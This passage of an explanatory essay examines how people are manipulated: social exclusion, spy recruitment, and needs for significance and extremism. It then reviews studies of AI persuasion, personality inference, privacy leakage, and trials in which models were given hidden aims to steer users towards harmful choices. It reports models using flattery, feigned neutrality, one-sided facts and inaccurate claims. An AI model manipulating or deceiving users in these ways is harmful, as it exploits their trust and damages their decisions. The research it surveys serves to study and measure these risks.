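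The stranger in the waiting room also made no attempt to seem understanding, yet students who had just felt ignored still pledged more. To find out whether apparent understanding adds anything, researchers would have to vary it too, with some excluded students meeting a stranger who seemed to understand them and others meeting one who only asked for money.

Exclusion doesn't make people follow just anybody. In other experiments, excluded people conformed more to a unanimous majority that was wrong. But *Kip Williams's List of Cyberball Publications* includes a 2015 paper by Byrne, Carter-Sowell and others titled *Ostracism Reduces Reliance on Poor Advice from Others during Decision Making*. People may win acceptance by agreeing with a group or giving to a band, but not by privately following bad advice.

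### How recruiters of spies describe these needs

The FBI's brochure on elicitation warns staff about flattery and people who exploit their wish to feel appreciated. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in a CIA journal in 2013, looks at the same wishes from the recruiter's side. CIA officers traditionally explained people's motives for spying with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Ego covers people with a grievance about recognition, such as a military officer passed over for promotion.

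Burkett thinks that MICE is too simple and that it encourages officers to see agents as flawed people they must control. He instead recommends six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with what they have already done, agree with people they like and copy what others do.

Of the principles, liking depends most on apparent understanding. Burkett recommends flattery and finding things in common. As the relationship warms, the officer learns where the potential agent has low self-esteem or feels undervalued, and moves from associate to friend to confidant. Burkett wants the agent to come to believe that the officer is one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who "truly understands him", and hopes the belief will be justified. Ruth went through much the same sequence with Martin.

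Accurate understanding seems to matter more as the relationship continues. An officer who assumes that a committed agent spies only for money may make the agent feel like hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a former operations officer who often saw colleagues stop an agent's pay to enforce discipline and thought this often led to unreliable information.

Burkett argues from cases and from Cialdini's research, and gives no success rates for any of these methods. Some of the evidence he cites favours money as a simpler explanation. In a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, most said that money was their only or main motive, including 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. Spies may not know or admit their motives, but these figures don't support the idea that a longing for recognition motivates most espionage.

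Burkett uses the case of Aldrich Ames to show that money alone doesn't explain why people spy. Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, then told him that his safety was their one concern and that they could protect him better if they knew which of their own people might expose him to the CIA. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He may have responded to Cherkashin's concern for him, but he also had a practical reason to name people who could have sent him to prison. The account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and a recruiter has an interest in making his methods look skillful.

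Burkett also recommends making a large request and then retreating to a smaller one, which is supposed to create a sense of obligation. Carter-Sowell and colleagues tried this with some of their students by first asking for $100. It worked no better than a plain request, although $100 may have seemed unreasonable to the students.

The target can recognise the pattern more easily in the whole relationship than in any one remark, because friends flatter and listen too. Burkett's account suggests several warning signs. A new acquaintance becomes a confidant unusually fast, or does small favours that leave the target feeling indebted. The first request is for something trivial but not public, such as an internal telephone directory, and later requests are more serious. The acquaintance may also press the target to act before an opportunity disappears. Ruth could have asked herself whether she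 would have sent the file to a man who had never praised her. She could also have described the whole exchange to a colleague, who had not been praised.

### The quest for significance and violent extremism

Researchers have tested the quest for significance mainly as an explanation of violent extremism. According to the theory, extremism requires a person who feels a need for significance, an ideology that presents violence as a way to earn it, and a network of people who support that ideology. An extremist group can therefore offer a humiliated or lonely person both companions and a heroic role. The group also tells the recruit what his humiliation means and who is to blame for it, which Martin did not do for Ruth.

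Wood and Hales combined 248 correlations between psychological needs and extremism, from 75 samples with 30,082 participants. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Some researchers measured how far people's needs were satisfied, for example by asking whether they felt like outsiders, while others measured how strongly people desired something, such as acceptance.

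| What researchers measured | Correlation with extremism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of a need | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Desire for a need | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Relatedness (belonging), both kinds of measure | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 |
| Self-esteem, both kinds of measure | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Reputation and respect, both kinds of measure | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.20 |

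People whose needs were less satisfied were slightly more extreme, and people with stronger desires were somewhat more so. If scores follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average desire would also be above average in extremism, compared with 50 if there were no connection. For people whose needs were less satisfied than average, the figure would be about 53. The last three rows combine satisfaction, which is linked to less extremism, with desire, which is linked to more, so they probably understate the role of each need.

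Almost all of this evidence concerns attitudes and intentions. Only two of the 248 correlations involved extremist behaviour, and 218 came from people who were not extremists, such as college students. Greater need was associated with more Islamist extremism but less far-left extremism, so an unmet need doesn't push people towards every kind of extremism.

Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *Significance Quest*, combined 42 studies and found a similar contrast. Violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance but only weakly with the need for it. In both analyses, seeking something predicted extremism better than lacking it. This may be because many people who feel insignificant do nothing about it, while those who report a quest have already begun looking for a remedy. However, the two teams drew on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence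 than if they had used separate studies.

It is unclear whether significance matters once stronger influences are taken into account. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries about their willingness to use violence for a cause. It compared the 12 factors with the strongest associations in an earlier meta-analysis, which did not include loss of significance. Three factors remained consistently associated with this willingness: justifying violence to oneself, a rigid passion for the cause, and the belief that one's group suffers discrimination. The first two were also associated with it among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, but the evidence for perceived discrimination was weaker there. The survey was correlational too and did not test whether one factor leads to another, so a humiliation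 could still be what first draws someone to a cause.

*The abortion divide* cites experimental and other evidence that exclusion can contribute to radicalisation, partly because excluded people come to identify more strongly with a group. Evidence on cult recruitment is even weaker, and many claims about it extend findings like these to groups that nobody has studied in the same way.

### Are these needs a weakness?

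Everyone has these needs, and most people meet them through family, friends and work without harm. The needs make manipulation possible, but because everyone shares them, they can't explain why Martin succeeded with Ruth when he might have failed with the person at the next stand.

Defenders of the theories can reply that people differ in how well they have met their needs. The marching-band experiment and the small correlation between unsatisfied needs and extremism both support this. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, reports good evidence that loss of significance is common among radical offenders. But it is also common among other people, so the finding means little without a comparison group. *Grassroots community actors leading the way* describes research by Kruglanski and colleagues in which people with extremist ideologies were more likely to pursue their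 ideological goals if they had failed at work or suffered rejection or abuse. Everyone in that research was already an extremist, so it can't show why people become extremists.

*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* concludes that the influence of social isolation depends mainly on how it develops over time, rather than on whether someone is isolated at a given moment. Someone who has just lost his friends may be at greater risk than someone who has lived alone contentedly for years.

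Even a real difference in risk would be little help in predicting what any one person will do. Suppose that 200,000 people in a city of a million feel insignificant, that this triples their chance of joining a violent group, and that 100 people join. About 43 of the recruits would come from the 200,000 and the other 57 from everyone else. More than 99.9% of the people who felt insignificant would never join.

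Another objection is that a theory of needs can explain any behaviour after the fact. Its supporters can say that an excluded student gave money to a stranger to regain acceptance, or that she shouted at him to regain control or get noticed. Wood and Hales themselves suggest that low self-esteem could lead people to extremism as a way to feel better about themselves, or make them conform because they need approval. A supporter of significance quest theory could also count perceived discrimination, one of the factors that held up in the survey by Bélanger and colleagues, as a loss of significance. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a systematic review of 84 studies, found that researchers measured and manipulated significance in very different ways, which leaves plenty of room for such interpretations.

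The objection is good against explanations of single cases, including Ruth's, but it has less force when researchers commit to a prediction in advance. For example, Carter-Sowell and colleagues say that excluded people tend to be helpful and compliant when they have a chance of acceptance, and hostile when they have little or no chance. Researchers could test this by randomly telling some excluded participants that they will meet the group again and others that they won't. If both groups were equally compliant, the explanation would be wrong.

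## Whether an AI that knows a person persuades better

Martin had to get Ruth talking before he could learn about her grievance. A chatbot may have months of someone's conversations to draw on before it tries to persuade them of anything, so many people expect AI to become unusually good at changing minds. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI can infer a person's traits and state of mind from what they write.
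2. A message tailored to those traits and that state of mind persuades better than an untailored one.
3. The advantage of tailoring will grow as models improve.

One premise can be false even if another is true. For example, a model might describe someone's personality accurately but persuade them no better as a result, if the same arguments work on nearly everybody.

### Inferring traits from text

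Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). Researchers test how well a model judges these traits by asking it to score a person from something they have written or said, then comparing its scores with the person's own answers to a questionnaire.

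In early tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from Facebook posts with modest accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. At 0.3, a model that sorted people into above and below average on a trait would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Chatbots did better when instructed to assess the user's personality during a conversation. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reports average correlations of about 0.45 with such instructions, enough to sort about 65% of people correctly. Correlations were lowest when the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant, perhaps because an assistant has less reason to ask personal questions.

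In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models either daily video diaries or recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings at least as well as several established benchmarks, including how well ratings by other people match self-ratings. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, so they captured more than how people like to describe themselves. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* leads with the claim that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. That claim goes beyond what the researchers tested, because they did not compare the models with participants' own friends or relatives.

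Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got much weaker results from interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on the other four traits. Yet when the researchers ran one model three times, its scores hardly changed. Someone who asks a chatbot twice for a personality profile may therefore get the same answer and wrongly take this as a sign of accuracy.

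The study's questionnaire had only two questions per trait, a crude measure that limits how high any correlation could go. The OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Mini, was also small. In the published version, Zhu (2025) added GPT-5 Mini and still described the task as challenging.

Facts about a person may be easier to infer than personality. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers gave Meta's open model Llama 3.3 people's ChatGPT histories with identifying details removed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Some of its explanations relied on stereotypes, and it made more mistakes about some groups than others.

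*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as personal assistants. Each assistant had stored memories about an invented user, three of which pointed to a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant answered a routine message on the user's behalf, for instance about a hotel booking. Another model then tried to guess the attribute from only the message and the reply. For example, a reply that asked for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast would suggest diabetes.

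When the assistants had ordinary instructions, the guesser found the attribute in 19–61% of cases, depending on the assistant. It had three guesses at each of five replies, and the researchers subtracted the cases it got right when the assistant had no sensitive memories. When the assistants had instructions to protect privacy, the range fell to 16–37%. Three of the five assistants then named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but still revealed it indirectly in 16–25%.

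These percentages show that a model can work out a secret from a few practical details. They don't measure how often a model could detect diabetes from a real person's messages, because the users were invented and models wrote the replies. A manipulator might also learn something private about a target by writing to the target's assistant, without having to win the target's trust.

### Working out what someone believes

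A persuader also needs to know what a person believes and wants at the moment. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. In a standard test, a character called Sally puts her marble in a basket and doesn't see somebody move it to a box. The person or model being tested has to predict where she will look for it. Language models learned to answer such questions correctly, but their answers became less consistent when researchers altered the stories slightly. The test also measures only prediction, whereas a persuader has to change what somebody thinks.

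*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. In a simplified version, the target wants only for AI to develop faster. She knows that proposal C would speed it up slightly, but not that A would speed it up more and B most of all. To get her to choose A, the persuader should tell her about A and keep quiet about B. He can only work this out if he knows what she wants and what she already knows.

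In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. OpenAI's o3 model excelled when it could see the program's values and knowledge, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. Unlike Martin with Ruth, o3 failed to draw out what its target cared about and then use it.

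The researchers then replaced the program with human targets, who played an assigned role in one experiment and kept their own opinions in another. o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see the target's values and knowledge. Moore and colleagues think people were more cooperative than the program and, unlike it, responded to o3's rhetoric.

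The model dates from 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding out what a target wants. But the experiments show that a model can persuade people without demonstrating this ability, so changing someone's mind is poor evidence that the model understood them.

### Advertisements and debates

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report some of the best-known evidence for tailoring in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They asked early ChatGPT models to write messages for people with particular traits, such as an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, 30 of 33 comparisons favoured messages that matched the reader, and 20 of those were statistically significant.

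Most of these studies compared messages written for one kind of person with messages written for another, so an extravert might prefer the extravert's advertisement either because it suits her or because the introvert's puts her off. The final study avoided this problem by comparing tailored advertisements with generic ones. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was statistically significant. Nobody had to buy anything, so these results concern opinions and stated intentions.

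The researchers also took people's traits from questionnaires, which an advertiser would rarely have. In one study, people who saw the advertisement written for extraverts were willing to pay about $33 more for the iPhone for each standard deviation of extraversion. If the advertiser used a model's estimates that correlated at 0.3 with the questionnaire scores, each standard deviation of estimated extraversion would add only about $10. Errors in estimating people's traits therefore reduce the benefit of tailoring, even if tailoring works well with accurate information.

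Studies of political messages have had mixed results. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated advertisements as more persuasive when the text matched their openness to experience. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, describe an experiment in which messages were no more persuasive when tailored to people's demographic details. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected other experiments to find some benefit from tailoring.

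*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in conversation. Its 900 participants each debated a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

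Debating GPT-4 when it had a participant's personal details raised the odds that the participant would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with debating a human who lacked those details. The researchers translate this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents didn't benefit from having the details.

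GPT-4 beat humans convincingly only when it had the personal details, but showing that the details made it more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The odds ratios, 1.81 with the details and 1.22 without, imply that having them raised the odds by about 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed the figure to P = 0.07 and wrote that the comparison can't establish an advantage from personalisation. The study is still often cited as proof that tailoring works.

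### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

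The researchers tailored conversations in three ways. They told the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that came with personal details, or used those details to choose between possible replies. Untailored conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points on average, and tailoring added 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects:

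| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant, all methods combined | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, in open models | 2.32 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

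The last two rows concern post-training, the adjustments developers make after initial training. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one using these predictions.

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points of extra movement. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have helped. But persuasive post-training also tended to increase the number of claims, which supports their explanation that the claims made the models more persuasive.

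Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging, resembles the attentive listening that Martin used. Telling the model to use it was one of the less successful instructions, and worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the technique may suit human campaigners better, for example if people see AI as less empathetic.

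### The cost in accuracy

The persuasive models were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, checkers rated 62% of its claims as accurate, down from 78%. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. Switching from the older to the newer GPT-4o raised persuasion by 3.5 points but lowered accuracy by more than 12 percentage points.

False claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model trying to supply many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

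The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate, compared with one in an average conversation from the experiments. Giving people facts is normally a way of reasoning with them, but few people could check 22 claims while they chat. Someone who designed a chatbot to exploit this would be bypassing people's reasoning, and would not need to know anything about them individually.

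### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people what they thought of an advertisement or how much they would pay, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues asked for people's opinions on an issue, which may not change even when someone finds a message appealing.

The effect of tailoring may also depend on the subject. An advertisement for Rome can promote nightlife to an extravert and ancient ruins to an open-minded person, and both are real reasons to go, but the facts about a tax are the same for every reader. Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small effect as a sign that political arguments affect most people in similar ways.

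The untailored models could also read what participants wrote during the conversation. If someone said she opposed a new road because of the noise, any of the models could respond to that objection. The extra 0.43 points therefore measure what a model gains from background information, beyond what it can learn from the conversation. Conversations were more persuasive than short written messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Answering people's objections may explain some of that difference, although a conversation also leaves room for more facts.

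The result from Salvi and colleagues may be consistent with the larger experiments. Only about 150 people debated each of the two versions of GPT-4, so the range of plausible effects runs from a slight loss of persuasiveness to a very large gain. A small gain like the one in the British experiments falls well within that range.

### A chatbot that resembles its user

Knowledge of a person might still help a chatbot win their trust. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that resembles them. In the main experiment, 100 people took a personality test and then talked to two versions of GPT-4.1, one instructed to imitate their personality and the other to imitate its opposite. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

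Afterwards they rated how similar and how close they felt to each chatbot, whether they had enjoyed the conversation, whether they would chat again and whether the chatbot had understood them. Overall, 64 of the 100 felt closer to the chatbot that shared their personality. The average difference was 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

The imitation also wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones than its opposite, so some people may have preferred it only because it was more cheerful. An earlier experiment by the same researchers is partial evidence against this explanation. On average, people felt closer to a calm chatbot than to an anxious one, but the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one, even though it wrote more negative messages.

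These experiments suggest that a chatbot can use accurate information about someone to seem to understand them, which could matter more for what people disclose than for their political opinions. The experiments did not test whether people believed or obeyed the chatbot that resembled them.

### Larger models, repeated contact and memory

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were generally more persuasive, but there were exceptions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and about 9 for Grok 3, both of which were probably larger. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when the second model picked its replies. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* describes an earlier study in which each increase in size added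 less than the one before. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not fully apply to the much more capable models of late 2026.

A more persuasive model doesn't necessarily benefit more from tailoring. Suppose one model moves opinion by 8 points without personal details and 8.4 with them, and its successor moves it by 12 and 12.4. Knowing the person adds only 0.4 points in both cases. The overall effects of model size therefore don't support the premise that this advantage grows. Researchers would have to show that the gap between tailored and untailored messages widens from one model to the next.

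Repeated conversations could matter more than the size of the effect from any one of them. A month after a single conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on opinion remained. If 40% remained after each month and every monthly conversation added 10 points, the total just after each one would be 10, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off below 17. But people might get bored and resist, or come to trust the chatbot and move further each time, and we can't learn which from a follow-up after one conversation.

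Long-term memory would give a model more text about a person, but more text doesn't always improve its judgment of them. In the interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied, a model judged personality better from about 1,000 words or word fragments than from 100, but using the full transcript didn't improve the correlation further. Memory may do more to make users feel that the chatbot has paid attention to them than to improve its judgment. A remembered detail can make someone feel important, as one of Flett's adolescents reported, and a chatbot with stored memories can produce such details at any time. A useful experiment would randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without memory for several months, then measure how well understood they feel and how far their opinions move.

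Of the three premises, the best supported is that an AI can infer things about people, though its estimates of personality still vary in accuracy. Tailoring seems to make messages more persuasive, but in the largest experiments it added only about a twentieth of the effect of an untailored conversation. There is little evidence so far that better models will benefit more from tailoring, and models can become much more persuasive without it.

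## What happens when an AI is told to manipulate

A model can change people's minds without knowing much about them. Researchers have also given models an aim hidden from users, such as selling them an unsuitable product, and some have added a list of manipulative tactics. Comparing models with and without the list shows how much the tactics add to the effect of the hidden aim.

### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

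The largest of these trials is the one that Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, which made nine studies. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- One group talked to a model with a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics (the tactics version).
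- Another group talked to a model with a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate (the goal-only version). Its system prompt told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- The control group read six information cards that favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it, one of which involved money. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus ($3, £3 or ₹180) to a civic organisation. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser, and could also stake a further $1, £1 or ₹180 on their choice. The stake could double, stay the same or halve. In the health studies they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. They could then ask to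 see an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The organisations, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion grew stronger | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the tactics version did best | The goal-only version did worse than the cards |
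| Opinion changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The tactics version beat the goal-only version and the cards |
| Agreed to a petition or an adviser | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Committed money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This may be partly because the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive in the health studies, where they took the form of reviews from a focus group. A model that changed half of people's minds on two subjects would look much stronger next to cards that changed 30% than next to cards that changed 45%. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

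Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and disparaging other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the tactics version and 8.8% of replies from the goal-only version. But in these conversations the tactics version had no significant advantage in any of the four outcomes.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with people's behavior. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so these associations don't show which tactics work.

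Some of the tactics counted in the 8.8% may have been fair argument, since a warning about a real danger can appeal to fear without misleading anyone. People may also have changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons, which is why Akbulut's team calls its measure of success "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. The eight tactics don't include flattery or a show of sympathy, so the study provides little evidence about whether apparent understanding gives a model influence.

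Results also varied by country: participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to sign, donate or pay, even though fewer of them became more certain of their opinion. The policies and some of the wording differed between countries, so nationality may not explain the whole difference.

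### Bad advice from a helpful assistant

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to consider three imaginary situations, either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as dealing with a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that didn't exist or that would make the buyer dependent on them, and the harmful emotional ones included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

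Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The neutral assistant tried to benefit the user. The manipulative one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus tactics from the psychological literature.

| Assistant | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Financial: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
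|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, with 35.8% of people moving to a harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant and 62.3% after talking to the one with only a hidden aim. The gap is large either way, but it compares a bad adviser with a good one, because the neutral assistant was steering people towards the best option. The study had no group without an assistant, which would have shown how much worse off people were than if they had decided alone.

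Most participants thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. In the financial situations, 87% rated the assistant with only a hidden aim as helpful, compared with 79% for the one that also had tactics and 98% for the neutral assistant. The researchers didn't ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but 13% of those who met the assistant with only a hidden aim mentioned one, as did 29% of those who met the one with tactics. With about 38 people in each group, that is roughly 5 people compared with 11. Tactics may make manipulation easier to notice, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

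The assistant given manipulation tactics tended to use ones that make people feel good, such as charm. It used guilt in only about 2% of its financial replies and 5% of its emotional ones. In the financial situations, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option. This fits the idea that an unmet need for recognition makes people easier to influence, but people with lower self-esteem may just have trusted their own judgment less. The finding is also tentative because the researchers examined several traits in a small sample.

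### Hidden aims that help or harm the user

In the study by Shen and colleagues, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The harmful hidden aims included encouraging dependence, promoting purchases and extracting private information. Each had a matching beneficial aim, such as encouraging the user to seek support from friends or showing them cheaper alternatives. In the researchers' example of encouraging dependence, the model uses a lonely user's introversion as a reason to offer itself as the one place she can turn to.

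When the model had a hidden harmful aim, people's beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction. Beneficial aims had no detectable effect, with average shifts of −2.8 and −0.4 points in the two groups. Giving the model details about the user's personality and circumstances did not significantly change either result. When the model had no hidden aim, beliefs shifted by 3.5 points without these details and −0.5 with them, so ordinary conversation explains little of the 10-point effect.

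The researchers point out that people may already have agreed with the beneficial messages. If someone rates the importance of seeing friends at 90 out of 100, that rating can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. The results therefore don't show that harmful advice is naturally more convincing. A fairer comparison would use harmful and beneficial claims that people are equally undecided about at the start.

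The team repeated the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points, almost the same as the 15.7 with GPT-4o. But this average counts movement in any direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't show whether harmful aims again had more effect than beneficial ones.

Shen and colleagues then asked four models to read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, and adding the person's demographic details and personality scores clearly helped only one model. The models also knew each person's starting belief, which itself helps predict the change because someone at 95 can hardly go higher. The predictions therefore suggest some understanding of how people respond to a conversation, but they don't show how much of their accuracy came from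 understanding the individual.

### How the results fit together

The studies varied different things, so DeepMind's results don't necessarily conflict with those of the other two. Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics often made no difference, whereas people who talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden aim made much worse choices or changed their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues compared two models that both had a covert goal and changed only the instructions about how to reach it. Shen and colleagues changed the goal and gave the models with harmful and beneficial aims the same kinds of tactics.

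Both results can hold if the aim matters more than the tactics. A shopping assistant that wants to sell an overpriced phone can describe the phone's camera at length, not mention the cheaper model and answer every question politely. The customer may buy the phone even if the assistant never frightens or flatters her. The trial by Sabour and colleagues supports this explanation, because it varied both the aim and the tactics and found that the hidden aim had a large effect while adding tactics had almost none.

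The studies also used different comparison groups. DeepMind's control group was given one-sided cards, which makes the effect of a covert goal look smaller. In the other studies, the control groups talked to an assistant that either had no covert goal or was trying to help them.

The tactics may still work. The groups in the trial by Sabour and colleagues were so small that its results are consistent with a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction. DeepMind's groups were much larger, and the tactics did help with one financial outcome and one health outcome. The assistants without special instructions may have used charm too. To isolate the effect of apparent understanding, researchers could give two assistants the same hidden aim and the same facts, and have only one of them express sympathy and claim to know the user.

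For now, these trials suggest that a manipulative assistant can influence people in large part because they assume it is trying to help them. Martin needed a conversation to earn Ruth's trust, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually already trusts it to some extent.

### How readily models try

The trials show how people respond when a model has a hidden aim. Other researchers test whether models will follow instructions to pursue one, usually with a second model playing the user so that nobody gets hurt.

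*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as a nervous saver choosing an investment. Each model received a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, then chatted for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. The model also wrote out its plans, which the simulated user couldn't see. GPT-4o then read the plans and the replies and scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

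Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. These four were also among the five models that users rated highest overall. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower for manipulation, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative. The most common strategies included excessive empathy or flattery and pretending to be neutral. No model flatly denied facts that the user had described.

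The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how manipulative any of them is. The judge's instructions were to count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the model had planned it, to find as many strategies as possible, and not to give zeros lightly. Human raters agreed with the judge only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46. At that level, the raters and the judge would agree on whether a conversation was more manipulative than average about 65% of the time.

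The benchmark provides even less evidence about whether the strategies work. Yue and colleagues report that simulated users held on to their own judgment much less when manipulation scores were high, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both the manipulation and how well users kept their own judgment. The simulated users were also told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model touched on a weakness, which built much of the apparent effect into the test.

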